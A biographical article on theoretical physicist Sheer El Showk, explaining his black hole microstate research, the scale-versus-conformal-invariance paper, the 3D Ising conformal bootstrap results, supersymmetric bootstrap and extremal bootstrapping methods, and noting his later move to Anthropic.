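# Sheer El Showk: from conformal bootstrap physics to Anthropic

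## Education and early research on black holes, 1996 to 2011

Sheer El Showk is a theoretical physicist who left academic research for software and in December 2021 joined Anthropic, a company that builds language models, the neural networks behind AI assistants. El Showk's physics papers, which spell the name El-Showk, deal first with black holes in string theory and with questions about quantum gravity that no experiment can yet test. Later papers deal with the conformal bootstrap, a numerical method for finding out which theories of a certain highly symmetric kind can exist by checking them for consistency. Its results can be checked in a laboratory. The best known of the papers, from 2012 and 2014, apply the bootstrap to the three-dimensional Ising model, the textbook model of a magnet.

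### Degrees and first posts

The only source for El Showk's earliest years is an employment profile, The Org's *Sheer El Showk*. It lists a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1996 to 2000, then a job as lead developer at Saraf Software Solutions, where El Showk managed work on a system for registering internet domains. It also lists a master's degree and doctorate at the University of Amsterdam from 2003 to 2009.

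The Amsterdam years are better documented. According to the title pages of the doctoral thesis *Puzzles in Quantum Gravity*, El Showk defended it on 15 September 2009, with the string theorist Jan de Boer as supervisor. De Boer's *CV* also lists El Showk among the doctoral students who finished that year. In the thesis, El Showk mentions a master's thesis, four years of doctoral training and almost six years at the university's Institute for Theoretical Physics, which fits the profile's starting date of 2003.

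El Showk then took a postdoctoral post at CEA Saclay, a research centre near Paris. Again, only The Org gives the start date, 2010, but two papers from January 2011 list El Showk at Saclay. One of them acknowledges a Rubicon grant from NWO, the Dutch research funder. Rubicon pays for recent PhDs to work at leading foreign institutes for up to 24 months, according to NWO's *Four young physicists go abroad with Rubicon* (2012).

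### Black holes and lost information

String theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings. El Showk's first doctoral project, which fills the second part of the thesis, concerned a simplified "topological" version of string theory on G2 manifolds. These are seven-dimensional shapes that could contain the unseen dimensions of M-theory, the theory presumed to underlie string theory. With de Boer and two colleagues, El Showk worked out which branes (extended objects on which strings can end) this version allows and which theories describe them. They had also hoped to unify two older topological theories but did not succeed.

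El Showk then changed subjects, and explains in the preface that the new work came from a wish to draw "general and relevant lessons about nature" from string theory, even though no experiment yet supports the theory itself. Black holes raise the same paradoxes in every theory that reduces to Einstein's gravity at low energies. Some of those theories are much easier to calculate with than the one that describes our universe, because they have supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that relates the different kinds of particles and restricts how they interact. The bet is that the paradoxes depend only on features all these theories share. If so, their resolution in an easier theory should look roughly like their resolution in nature, whether or not string theory is right.

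The paradox is information loss. Stephen Hawking applied ordinary quantum theory near a black hole's horizon, the surface that nothing inside can escape. Spacetime curves only weakly near the horizon of a large black hole, so physicists would not normally expect quantum gravity to matter there. Hawking found that particles appear near the horizon in pairs, with one falling in and the other flying off. The two are entangled, meaning that they share a single quantum state and neither has a complete state of its own. The escaping particles carry away energy, so the black hole shrinks and finally disappears, leaving radiation entangled with nothing. Quantum mechanics does not allow this, because a fully specified state cannot evolve into a statistical mixture. El Showk points out that small corrections near the horizon do not help, because repairing the entangled state would take a large change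 to it. De Boer still listed the paradox among several puzzles in a 2023 talk, *Holographic Descriptions of Spacetime*.

Black holes also have an entropy, proportional to the area of the horizon. In the rest of physics, entropy counts the microscopic states that look alike from outside, such as the many possible arrangements of atoms in a gas at a given temperature. The thesis takes up the fuzzball conjecture, proposed by Samir Mathur and collaborators, which applies this idea to black holes. Under the conjecture, the familiar geometry, with its horizon and singularity, is an average over a huge number of microstates. None of them has a horizon, and a typical one differs from the average all the way out to where the horizon would be. If the conjecture is right, Hawking's calculation starts from the wrong assumption that the region around the horizon is quiet.

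Testing this requires examples of microstates. De Boer, El Showk, Ilies Messamah and Dieter Van den Bleeken took theirs from supergravity, the supersymmetric extension of Einstein's theory that approximates string theory at low energies. Supergravity has solutions with several charged centres, which from far away resemble one black hole with the same total charge, and some of these solutions are smooth and have no horizon. A solution with $N$ centres has $3N-3$ relative coordinates and $N-1$ conditions on the distances between centres, which leaves $2N-2$ free directions. That number is always even, as it must be if the space of solutions is to be a phase space, in which every position is paired with a momentum. In quantum mechanics, each state takes up at least a minimum volume of phase space, so the group could count quantum states by measuring the volume of the space of solutions.

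De Boer, El-Showk and colleagues (2008), in *Quantizing N=2 Multicenter Solutions*, applied the method to centres that can approach one another without limit. As the centres get closer, the geometry develops a throat, which in the classical theory can become infinitely deep while staying smooth and weakly curved. Quantum effects are large there, even though weak curvature would normally justify ignoring them. The deep throats occupy so little phase space that a whole family of geometries, visibly different over macroscopic distances, fits within a single cell, and no quantum state can be concentrated on just one of them. The probability vanishes at the infinitely deep throat, so the throat effectively ends at a finite depth.

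The fuzzball conjecture needs this kind of effect, but El Showk claims in the thesis only that the effect supports the conjecture's premise, not that it establishes the conjecture. These supersymmetric black holes also differ from Hawking's in that they have zero temperature and do not evaporate. El Showk says outright that information loss serves mainly as motivation.

The second finding was a disappointment. De Boer, El-Showk and colleagues (2009), in *A Bound on the Entropy of Supergravity?*, counted the smooth solutions made of a brane, its antibrane and any number of point-like charges in the plane midway between them, and compared the total with the entropy of the black hole that has the same charges. Write $q$ for the size of the point-like charge and $p^3$ for a cubic combination of the others. When $q$ is large, the entropy of the black hole is

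$$S = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{q\,p^3}{6}},$$

whereas the logarithm of the number of smooth states grows only as the cube root of the same product. Suppose $q\,p^3/6$ is a million. Leaving numerical factors aside, the black hole has something like $e^{1000}$ states and supergravity supplies $e^{100}$ of them, and the mismatch gets worse as the black hole gets bigger.

The shortfall might have come from the family of solutions the group chose, so they separately counted free supergravity particles moving in the corresponding background spacetime. To leading order this gave the same number, which makes the choice of family an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out. Other horizon-free solutions might exist that disappear when the interactions are switched off, and the free count would miss them, though the group knew of no example. El Showk's thesis also allows that gravity may be complete after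 all and that the group had applied quantum mechanics to it incorrectly. In 2011, *Double, Double Supertube Bubble* applied the estimate to a different black hole and again found too little entropy, but left open whether proposed objects called superstrata could exceed the bound. The 2009 evidence suggests that a typical microstate of a large black hole needs ingredients from string theory that supergravity lacks.

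### The turn to conformal field theory

El Showk continued to work on black holes after the thesis. *Publication data of El-Showk, Sheer*, a list kept by the Japanese research institute IPMU, includes further titles on the subject, such as *Moulting Black Holes*. But the two papers of January 2011 are not about black holes.

A quantum field theory describes particles and forces using fields that fill spacetime. A conformal field theory, or CFT, is a quantum field theory that looks the same under all transformations that preserve angles, including changes of scale. Its basic ingredients are local operators, which represent quantities that could be measured at a point, and correlation functions, which describe how operators at different points are statistically related. Each operator has a scaling dimension, a number that determines how it changes when all lengths are rescaled.

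String theory connects these theories to gravity through the AdS/CFT correspondence, which Juan Maldacena proposed in the late 1990s. In a magazine interview with British Publishers, de Boer describes it as an exact equivalence between a theory with gravity in $D+1$ dimensions and a theory without gravity in $D$ dimensions. The theory with gravity is set in anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a negatively curved spacetime, and the other theory is a CFT. De Boer explains that the dimensions can differ because the information that fits into a region with gravity grows with its surface area, not its volume. The black hole papers had already used the correspondence. If the throat were infinitely deep, excitations near the bottom would appear from outside to have almost no energy, and the matching CFT would need a continuous range of energies, which would be strange. The finite throat avoids this problem,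 and the group used its depth to estimate the smallest energy step in the CFT.

Most CFTs are not known to have a useful description in terms of gravity. El-Showk and Papadodimas (2011), in *Emergent Spacetime and Holographic CFTs*, asked which ones do, and why. They proposed three conditions:

- The central charge $c$, which measures how many degrees of freedom the theory has, is large.
- Only a few operators have a low scaling dimension.
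- The correlation functions of those few operators factorise, meaning that they break up into products of two-point functions, as they would for particles that ignore each other.

Operators that factorise behave in some ways like free fields, but they obey a linear equation of motion only in a spacetime with one more dimension than their own. A physicist who had never heard of AdS/CFT would therefore have a reason to invent the extra dimension, because it makes the equations simple. When weak interactions are added, they must satisfy crossing symmetry, the central condition of the conformal bootstrap, which requires a correlation function of four operators to be the same however the operators are paired. El-Showk and Papadodimas argued that the solutions to this condition arrange themselves naturally into Witten diagrams, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact in anti-de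 Sitter space.

Exact factorisation, however, requires $c$ to go to infinity, because every operator in a CFT interacts with the energy of the theory with a strength of order $1/\sqrt{c}$. The theory must then contain an enormous number of further operators, all but a few of high dimension. In the gravitational description, these high-dimension operators are the microstates of black holes, and El-Showk and Papadodimas saw no reason why ordinary fields in spacetime should represent them. This is consistent with the 2009 count. By their own account, the paper has few new technical results and much that experts already knew. It is useful because its argument starts from the consistency of the CFT and ends with gravity.

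The other paper, *What Maxwell Theory in d≠4 teaches us about scale and conformal invariance* (El-Showk, Nakayama and Rychkov, 2011), shows that in more than two dimensions a theory can be scale-invariant, meaning it looks the same at every scale, without having the full conformal symmetry. Its example is electromagnetism without charges, in a spacetime whose number of dimensions $d$ is three, or five or more. Physicists often assume that scale invariance implies conformal symmetry. Alexander Zamolodchikov and Joseph Polchinski had proved this in two dimensions for theories that are unitary (they give no negative probabilities) and meet two technical conditions, and many expected the same in higher dimensions.

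The argument is short. In a CFT every local operator is either a primary, whose correlation functions have a form that the symmetry dictates, or a descendant, which is a derivative of a primary. Take the electromagnetic field strength. If it were a primary, its two-point function would consist of factors

$$\eta_{\mu\nu} - 2\,\frac{x_\mu x_\nu}{x^2},$$

where $x$ is the separation of the two points and $\eta_{\mu\nu}$ the metric of flat spacetime. The actual calculation gives $d/2$ in place of the 2, so the two agree only for $d=4$. The field strength cannot be a descendant either, because no physical operator in the theory has a lower dimension for it to descend from.

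Adding operators can restore the conformal symmetry, but whether the enlarged theory is unitary depends on $d$. In three dimensions, the field strength becomes the derivative of a new scalar field, and the enlarged theory is an ordinary, unitary CFT. In five or more dimensions, the obvious operator to add is a vector with scaling dimension $d/2-1$, but unitarity requires at least $d-1$ for a primary vector. For $d=5$, the vector's scaling dimension is 1.5, and the minimum is 4. An antisymmetric tensor violates a similar bound, so the enlarged theory exists but is not unitary. El-Showk, Nakayama and Rychkov wondered whether every unitary scale-invariant theory might become conformal with enough added operators, but acknowledged that they had no evidence beyond their own examples.

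The result about electromagnetism was not entirely new. *Noether symmetries, energy-momentum tensors and conformal invariance in classical field theory* (2009) already contains the classical version, and *Tutorial on Scale and Conformal Symmetries in Diverse Dimensions*, also from January 2011, works through the same case. El Showk and the two co-authors added the argument from quantum operators and the analysis of how to repair the symmetry. The example has remained in use, appearing in the review *Scale invariance vs conformal invariance* (2013) and in *Scale without conformal symmetry in hydrodynamics* (2025). It is rather isolated, however, because the theory has no interactions, and in five or more dimensions the obvious ways of coupling it to matter also break the scale invariance. El Showk's paper also left the four-dimensional question open.

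## The 3D Ising papers, 2012 and 2014

The holography paper of January 2011 used crossing symmetry in an argument about quantum gravity. By the end of that year El Showk, still a postdoc at Saclay, was using the same condition to calculate properties of the 3D Ising model, a simple model of a magnet.

The Ising model puts a spin that can point only up or down on every site of a lattice, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins point the same way. Most spins line up at low temperatures, making the material magnetic, but this alignment disappears above a critical temperature $T_c$. At $T_c$, patches of aligned spins occur in every size, so the model looks the same at every scale. The critical exponents $\nu$ and $\eta$ describe the behaviour around this point. The correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another, grows as $|T-T_c|^{-\nu}$ when the temperature $T$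 approaches $T_c$. At $T_c$, the correlation between two spins a distance $r$ apart falls off as $1/r^{1+\eta}$.

In *Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap*, El-Showk, Paulos and colleagues (2012) recall that liquids at their critical point, mixtures of two fluids and magnets with one preferred axis all share the exponents $\nu$ and $\eta$, however different their atoms. Onsager and Kaufman solved the two-dimensional model exactly in the 1940s, but every attempt to solve the three-dimensional one failed. In 2000 Istrail proved that solving it on the lattice is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. His theorem does not rule out solving the continuum theory, which describes the critical point at distances much larger than the lattice spacing and is the theory the bootstrap targets.

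Good approximate values already existed. Some came from Monte Carlo simulations, which sample random spin configurations on a computer. Others came from the epsilon expansion, which starts just below four dimensions, where the theory is almost free, and extrapolates down to three. Its series diverges, so physicists have to resum it. Neither approach fully uses conformal symmetry, which Alexander Polyakov had conjectured for critical points in 1970.

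### The crossing equation

Two operators determine both exponents. The operator $\sigma$ is the continuum version of the spin, and $\epsilon$ is the continuum version of the product of two neighbouring spins. Their scaling dimensions give

$$\eta = 2\Delta_\sigma - 1, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{3-\Delta_\epsilon}.$$

To find the dimensions, the bootstrap uses the operator product expansion (OPE), which replaces two operators close together by a sum of single operators, each with its own coefficient. Take four spin operators at points $x_1$ to $x_4$, and write $x_{ij}$ for the distance between two of them. Conformal symmetry reduces their correlation function to a function $g(u,v)$ of two ratios,

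$$u=\frac{x_{12}^2x_{34}^2}{x_{13}^2x_{24}^2}, \qquad v=\frac{x_{14}^2x_{23}^2}{x_{13}^2x_{24}^2}.$$

Applying the OPE to the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 then gives

$$g(u,v)=\sum_{\Delta,\ell} p_{\Delta,\ell}\,G_{\Delta,\ell}(u,v),$$

with one term for each primary operator of dimension $\Delta$ and spin $\ell$. Symmetry alone dictates the functions $G_{\Delta,\ell}$, known as conformal blocks. Everything specific to the theory is in the list of operators and in the numbers $p_{\Delta,\ell}$. These are squares of OPE coefficients, which are real in a unitary theory, so none of them can be negative.

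Pairing 2 with 3 and 1 with 4 exchanges $u$ and $v$. The correlation function must come out the same, so

$$g(u,v)=\left(\frac{u}{v}\right)^{\Delta_\sigma} g(v,u).$$

The two sides cannot match term by term, because a single block on one side corresponds to an infinite sum on the other. In two dimensions, a much larger symmetry can reduce the sum to a few terms, and Belavin, Polyakov and Zamolodchikov solved the equation that way for a family of theories in 1984. They warned that the system was too complicated to solve exactly in higher dimensions.

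### How a bound arises

The way around this came from particle physics. *Conformal bootstrap* (Rychkov 2025), a history of the field by El Showk's co-author on the electromagnetism paper, dates it to August 2006. Riccardo Rattazzi and Rychkov were at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, studying a proposed theory of the Higgs boson. The theory required a four-dimensional CFT in which an operator $H$ has a dimension close to 1, while the first scalar (spin-zero operator) in the product of $H$ with itself has a much higher dimension than expected. They wanted to know how high that second dimension could be.

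They rewrote the crossing equation for $H$ as

$$\sum_{\Delta,\ell} p_{\Delta,\ell}\,F_{\Delta,\ell}=1, \qquad F_{\Delta,\ell}=\frac{r\,G_{\Delta,\ell}(u,v)-G_{\Delta,\ell}(v,u)}{1-r}, \qquad r=\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^{\Delta_H},$$

and plotted the functions $F$ along the line $u=z^2$, $v=(1-z)^2$, on which $z=1/2$ treats both pairings equally. At that point, the functions for spins 2, 4, 6 and so on all curve upwards. Those for spin 0 also curve upwards if $\Delta$ is above roughly 3.6, and downwards if it is below. But the right-hand side is a constant and does not curve at all. Terms that all curve upwards, added with non-negative coefficients, can never produce a constant. So any such theory must contain a scalar with a dimension below about 3.6, whatever else is in it.

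The second derivative is only one possible test. Any combination of derivatives rules out a proposed list of operators if it is positive for every operator on the list and zero or negative for the constant. Searching for such a combination, called a linear functional, is a problem in linear programming, which means optimising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Rattazzi, Rychkov, Erik Tonni and Alessandro Vichi published this numerical method in 2008. For about a year they had imposed the equation at scattered points, which gave unstable results, before they switched to a Taylor expansion around $z=1/2$, where each extra order can only strengthen the bound.

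### The corner, 2012

In 2009 Rychkov and Vichi noticed that the bound in two dimensions has a kink at the position of the Ising model. Rychkov argued in August 2011 that the kink should survive in three dimensions, and began working on it with Miguel Paulos, a postdoc in Paris. David Poland, David Simmons-Duffin, Vichi and El Showk joined soon afterwards, and the group held its first call on 13 October. Vichi sent round the first plot with something like a kink on 11 November. Rychkov credits Poland and Paulos with finding key formulas but does not single out a contribution by El Showk to this first paper.

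The main obstacle was computing the conformal blocks, which have fairly simple closed formulas in two and four dimensions but had none the group could use in three. El-Showk and colleagues started on the line $z=\bar z$, where the two variables describing the points' positions are equal. There they wrote the blocks for spins 0 and 1 in terms of standard hypergeometric functions and used a recursion relation to get the blocks for all higher spins. A differential equation that every block satisfies then gave the derivatives in directions away from the line. This was enough because linear programming needs only derivatives at one point, and the procedure works in any number of dimensions.

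For each value of $\Delta_\sigma$, the group then computed the highest $\Delta_\epsilon$ that the crossing equation allows. The curve starts at the free theory, where $\Delta_\sigma=0.5$ and $\Delta_\epsilon=1$, and rises to a sharp bend very close to the Ising values from earlier methods. Those values were $\Delta_\sigma=0.5182(3)$ and $\Delta_\epsilon=1.413(1)$, where the brackets give the uncertainty in the last digit. The bound excluded about half of the rectangle allowed by these error bars.

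Other bounds change abruptly at the same $\Delta_\sigma$. Every local CFT contains the stress tensor, a spin-2 operator that describes energy and momentum. The upper limit on the dimension of the next spin-2 operator drops from about 5.7 to about 3.5 at this $\Delta_\sigma$. The lower limit on the central charge $c$ has a minimum nearby, at 0.94 to 0.95 times the free-field value.

The bounds show only where theories cannot exist, so a real theory could lie anywhere in the allowed region. The group could not explain why the Ising model should sit at a corner of it.

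### Reading a theory off the boundary

The kink gave two numbers, but a CFT has infinitely many operators. In *Bootstrapping Conformal Field Theories with the Extremal Functional Method* (2012), El-Showk and Paulos showed how to recover many of them from the boundary. When the crossing equation is truncated to finitely many derivatives, each possible operator corresponds to a vector, and all combinations of these vectors with non-negative coefficients form a cone. The equation has a solution if a certain target vector lies in this cone. Raising the minimum dimension of the first scalar shrinks the cone until the target lies on one of its faces. Then only the operators whose vectors span that face can appear in the solution, since adding any other would move the sum off the face, and the solution is generally unique.

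The method's three steps are therefore to find the functional that just touches the boundary, list the operators for which it gives zero, and solve a set of linear equations for their coefficients.

El-Showk and Paulos tested it on the two-dimensional Ising model, whose exact solution is known, using only $\Delta_\sigma=1/8$ as input. With two derivatives, the face contains two operators, $\epsilon$ and the stress tensor, and the method gives $\Delta_\epsilon\approx1.03$ and $c\approx0.45$, compared with exact values of 1 and 0.5. With more derivatives, the method found $c$ to six digits and about fifteen OPE coefficients to within 1% in a few hours on a laptop. According to Rychkov, these results convinced some members of the Ising group who had doubted that the idea was practical.

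The method was harder to use in three dimensions. It works only for a theory on the boundary and needs $\Delta_\sigma$ as an input, but nobody knew the exact $\Delta_\sigma$ of the three-dimensional model or could prove that the model lay on the boundary.

### Minimising the central charge, 2014

The same six physicists took up both problems in the sequel, *Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (El-Showk, Paulos and colleagues, 2014). They conjectured that the Ising model has the smallest central charge, $c$, of any unitary solution to the crossing equation. Rychkov credits El Showk with proposing to minimise $c$ instead of maximising $\Delta_\epsilon$. By the time of the sequel, El Showk had moved to CERN's Theory Division, some time between November 2012, the date of his paper with Paulos, and March 2014.

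Minimising $c$ at a given $\Delta_\sigma$ takes a single optimisation, whereas finding the largest $\Delta_\epsilon$ took a long series of trial values. This is because the coefficient of the stress tensor, one of the unknowns in the linear program, is proportional to $\Delta_\sigma^2/c$, so minimising $c$ means maximising that coefficient. Near the Ising point both procedures seemed to lead to the same solution. Minimising $c$ also selects $\Delta_\sigma$, because the curve of minimal $c$ has its lowest point at the Ising model, whereas the curve of maximal $\Delta_\epsilon$ only bends there and keeps rising.

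The conjecture needed two restrictions. The minimum is only local, for $\Delta_\sigma$ between 0.5 and about 1. The group also had to exclude solutions with $\Delta_\epsilon$ below about 1, some of which have a smaller $c$. They suspected that these solutions do not correspond to any real theory.

The work took two years instead of the few months they had expected, largely because existing linear programming software did not carry enough digits. Simmons-Duffin wrote a new solver in C++, and El Showk and Rychkov wrote another in Python. Both use George Dantzig's simplex algorithm. The possible solutions to a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. The algorithm moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the result at each step. In the bootstrap, each step adds one operator to the solution and removes another.

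The standard algorithm chooses from a finite list, but scaling dimensions vary continuously. Early bootstrap work had restricted them to a grid, which was slow and could introduce errors. The new solvers approximate the benefit of adding an operator by a function of $\Delta$ that is very quick to evaluate, and search for the best $\Delta$ directly. That let the group impose 231 equations from the Taylor expansion, three times as many as in 2012. Each value of $\Delta_\sigma$ near the Ising point took about 55 hours on one processor core. The group estimated a total of two or three years of single-core time, and about a thousand years for Monte Carlo simulations to match the accuracy.

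The results were $\Delta_\sigma=0.518154(15)$ and $\Delta_\epsilon=1.41267(13)$. The exponents follow directly:

$$\eta = 2(0.518154)-1 \approx 0.0363, \qquad \nu=\frac{1}{3-1.41267}\approx 0.630.$$

A value of 0.630 for $\nu$ means that bringing a magnet ten times closer to its critical temperature makes the correlation length about 4.3 times longer. The best earlier simulation, by Martin Hasenbusch in 2010, gave $\eta=0.03627(10)$ and $\nu=0.63002(10)$. The bootstrap values agree with these and have error bars two to three times smaller. They differ from the results of a 2003 simulation by about two standard deviations.

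The solutions also gave El-Showk and colleagues a clue to why the boundary bends. As $\Delta_\sigma$ increases towards its Ising value, the coefficient of one scalar falls towards zero. Unitarity forbids negative coefficients, so the solution cannot continue smoothly and has to change abruptly. A spin-2 operator disappears in the same way when $\Delta_\sigma$ approaches the Ising value from above. The Ising model thus appears to have fewer operators than its neighbours on the boundary. A larger symmetry explains a similar disappearance in two dimensions, but the group could not identify a symmetry responsible for it in three.

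### Whether the model is solved

Both titles begin with "Solving", but neither paper solves the 3D Ising model exactly. At the end of the 2012 paper, the group acknowledged that they had not solved the model but had "cornered" it. The bootstrap gives numerical estimates of $\Delta_\sigma$ rather than the formula an exact solution would provide. In 2014 the group raised the possibility that the critical model has an exact solution, but they did not know how to derive one from their numbers.

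The 2014 values also depend on the conjecture. Their error bars show the distance between the kink and the minimum of $c$ at 231 equations, which the group expected to merge as the number of equations grows. If the Ising model were somewhere else, the error bars would not measure the uncertainty in its values.

Three months later, Filip Kos, Poland and Simmons-Duffin removed this dependence in *Bootstrapping Mixed Correlators in the 3D Ising Model* (2014). They combined the correlation function of four $\sigma$ operators with those of two $\sigma$ and two $\epsilon$, and of four $\epsilon$. In the mixed case, some terms contain the product of two different OPE coefficients. This product can be positive or negative, so the positivity argument fails for single terms. They therefore arranged the coefficients in matrices and required each matrix, instead of each number, to be positive semidefinite.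 This takes semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation.

Instead of the conjecture, they assumed that $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ are the only relevant scalars, meaning scalars with a dimension below 3. Each relevant scalar corresponds to a quantity that an experimenter must tune to reach the critical point. Water needs two, temperature and pressure, so the assumption has direct experimental support. The assumption left a tiny allowed region around $\Delta_\sigma=0.51820(14)$ and $\Delta_\epsilon=1.4127(11)$. The error bars are eight or nine times wider than those from minimising $c$, but they depend on a much better supported assumption, and the earlier values fall within them. Rychkov recounts that the Ising group had tried adding the correlation function of four $\epsilon$ operators before the sequel and had seen no improvement, so the improvement came from the mixed terms.

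Mixed correlators soon surpassed the 2014 precision as well. *Bootstrapping the Minimal 3D SCFT* (2018) quotes $\Delta_\sigma=0.5181489(10)$ and $\Delta_\epsilon=1.412625(10)$ from later work of this kind. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) added correlation functions of the stress tensor, which brought the accuracy to between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$. Ghosh and Zheng (2026) quote the current best value, $\Delta_\sigma=0.518148806(24)$, in *Bootstrapping 3D Conformal Field Theories with Product Analytic Functionals*. The 2014 result differs from this value by about 0.000005, roughly a third of the error stated in 2014.

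However, the idea behind that result is probably only approximately right. Ghosh and Zheng used a different, faster-converging set of functionals to calculate the highest possible $\Delta_\epsilon$ at the Ising value of $\Delta_\sigma$. The limit is slightly above the true $\Delta_\epsilon$, and the solution on the boundary reproduces the leading Ising operators but misses or misplaces some of the higher ones. So the Ising model seems to lie just inside the boundary. They tested the maximum of $\Delta_\epsilon$, not the minimum of $c$, but the 2014 conjecture places the model on the boundary in either case. The conjecture seems to have worked because the gap is so small.

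The 2012 paper calls its bounds "rigorous", apart from numerical errors that the group could make as small as it liked. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, objects that published bounds of this kind are not theorems, because the computer tests separate points rather than whole regions, checks a finite number of spins, approximates the conformal blocks and rounds its numbers. One of the later high-precision regions did come out too small because the search had not traced its outline finely enough.

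Reehorst closed all four gaps with exact arithmetic and proved the first mathematically rigorous bounds on the exponents, placing $\eta$ between 0.011 and 0.080 and $\nu$ between 0.565 and 0.690. The bounds hold for any unitary CFT that has the Ising model's up-down symmetry and meets certain conditions, including a starting range for $\Delta_\sigma$ and no spin-2 operator between the stress tensor and dimension 5.5. There is strong support for the conjecture that the critical Ising model is such a theory, but no one has proved even that it has conformal symmetry.

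## Last physics papers and the move to software companies, 2015 to 2021

After the second Ising paper, El Showk returned to Paris to work at LPTHE, a theoretical physics laboratory shared by the national research organisation CNRS and Pierre and Marie Curie University. The Org dates this post to 2015 and describes it as a leave from CERN, which is consistent with the addresses El Showk listed that year. *Bootstrapping SCFTs with Four Supercharges* (Bobev, El-Showk and colleagues, March 2015) gives both CERN and LPTHE. The slides for *Solving Conformal Theories with the Bootstrap* (El-Showk, 2015), dated 28 July, give only LPTHE.

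In those lecture slides, El Showk notes that older methods had found just five operators of the 3D Ising theory and none of its OPE coefficients. The bootstrap could supply many more, and he describes exact solutions above two dimensions as a long-term hope. The papers from his LPTHE years have more immediate goals. One project applied the bootstrap to theories where part of the answer is known exactly, and another tried to do the calculations with much less computing power.

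### Theories with four supercharges

In the Ising work, nobody could derive where the kink should be, so the group had to compare its position with simulations. Supersymmetry allows a stricter test because it fixes some scaling dimensions exactly.

The operations that turn one kind of particle into the other in a supersymmetric theory are its supercharges. Theories with many supercharges are very constrained, and physicists had already bootstrapped several of them. Nikolay Bobev, El Showk, Dalimil Mazáč and Miguel Paulos chose theories with only four, which are harder to control but may be of more use in describing nature. Their main target was the critical Wess–Zumino model, a supersymmetric relative of the Ising model with one basic field $\Phi$ and a cubic interaction. Half of the supercharges give zero when they act on $\Phi$. For operators of this type, called chiral, dimensions simply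 add up under multiplication. The cubic term must have dimension $d-1$ in $d$ spacetime dimensions, so

$$\Delta_\Phi=\frac{d-1}{3}.$$

For $d=4$ this gives 1, the value for a free field. For $d=3$ it gives $2/3$, so $\eta$ is exactly $1/3$ by the formula that relates it to the spin's dimension in the Ising model. The group wanted to bound the dimension of the first ordinary scalar in the product of $\Phi$ and its conjugate, which symmetry does not determine.

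They also let $d$ vary continuously between two and four, as El Showk and others had done without supersymmetry in *Conformal Field Theories in Fractional Dimensions*. This required a version of the superconformal algebra, the rules for combining all the symmetry operations, in which $d$ can be any number. They knew of no general proof that every rule is consistent for fractional $d$. They checked the full set of rules at whole numbers from zero to four, but checked values in between only after summing over some of the indices. From the algebra they derived superconformal blocks, which combine the contributions of all operators related by supersymmetry. These blocks have the same form as ordinary conformal blocks, with shifted dimensions.

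The resulting bound has three kinks, one of which is at $\Delta_\Phi=(d-1)/3$ for $2 \le d < 4$, exactly where the Wess–Zumino model should be. At $d=2$ the results agree with an exactly solvable theory, and just below $d=4$ they agree with the epsilon expansion. At $d=3$ the kink gives a dimension of about 1.9098 for the unknown scalar. The strength of the stress tensor's two-point function there is also close to the exact value calculated by other means. A companion paper, *Bootstrapping the Three-Dimensional Supersymmetric Ising Model*, covers the three-dimensional case in detail.

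This is stronger evidence that kinks can mark real theories than the 2012 plot was, because an exact formula predicted the kink's position. The results in fractional dimensions need more caution, since the bounds assume unitarity and Erramilli (2026), in *Upgrading Extremal Flows in the Space of Derivatives*, notes that a family of non-supersymmetric magnet models violates it there. The violations seem to involve only operators of high dimension, and calculations of ordinary size still work.

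### Following a solution along the boundary

A bootstrap plot is usually a curve through many points, and the standard method computes each point from scratch, even though neighbouring points have almost the same solution. The larger studies could take several years of processor time. In *Extremal bootstrapping* (2016), El-Showk and Paulos worked out how to get from one point to the next without repeating the optimisation.

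They started from their extremal functional method of 2012, which recovers a theory's operators from the boundary of the allowed region. With $N$ derivatives, the crossing equation for a solution on the boundary is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf v_i=\mathbf T.$$

Here $\mathbf v_i$ is the vector for an operator of dimension $\Delta_i$, $a_i$ is its squared OPE coefficient, and $\mathbf T$ is the target. The functional $\mathbf\Lambda$ gives zero for every operator in the solution and must not be negative for any other allowed operator. Plotted against $\Delta$, it therefore comes down to zero at $\Delta_i$ and turns up again, so its slope there is zero as well:

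$$\mathbf\Lambda\cdot\mathbf v_i=0,\qquad \mathbf\Lambda\cdot\partial_\Delta\mathbf v_i=0.$$

The slope condition does not apply to an operator at the edge of the allowed range, such as the first scalar when its dimension is being maximised. The functional may be negative just below that operator because no operators are allowed there.

These conditions are enough to determine the solution. Take $N=3$ and a solution with two operators, the first of them at the edge. The unknowns are two dimensions and two coefficients. The crossing equation supplies three conditions, and the zero slope at the second operator supplies the fourth. (The functional adds no unknowns, because up to an overall factor it is the one direction perpendicular to both vectors.) Solving such equations cold is difficult because they are nonlinear and have many solutions, most of them unphysical. Starting from a known solution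 is much easier:

1. Use linear programming to find one solution, the seed, for a chosen dimension $\Delta_\phi$ of the operator whose four-point function is under study.
2. Change $\Delta_\phi$ slightly. All the vectors shift a little, and the old solution now misses the target by a small amount $\delta\mathbf T$.
3. Adjust the dimensions and coefficients to cancel the miss. For small changes this means solving the linear equation
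$$\sum_i\left(\delta a_i\,\mathbf v_i+a_i\,\delta\Delta_i\,\partial_\Delta\mathbf v_i\right)=\delta\mathbf T,$$
together with linear versions of any slope conditions that the choice of functional does not already guarantee.
4. Put the small error that remains back into the same equations as a new $\delta\mathbf T$, and repeat until it is negligible. This is Newton's method for finding roots.
5. Use the result as the next seed.

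Applying $\mathbf\Lambda$ to the equation in step 3 shows how the bound itself moves. Every term vanishes except the one for the operator at the edge, which leaves

$$\delta\Delta_1=\frac{\mathbf\Lambda\cdot\delta\mathbf T}{a_1\,\mathbf\Lambda\cdot\partial_\Delta\mathbf v_1}.$$

Everything on the right except the small shift $\delta\mathbf T$ comes from the old solution, so one point on the curve is enough to find its slope.

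In a one-dimensional test, computing the seed took about 40 minutes on a single processor core. Each further point took about 25 seconds, including the corrections in step 4. At those rates, a curve of 100 points takes about 80 minutes, compared with 67 hours if every point needed its own optimisation.

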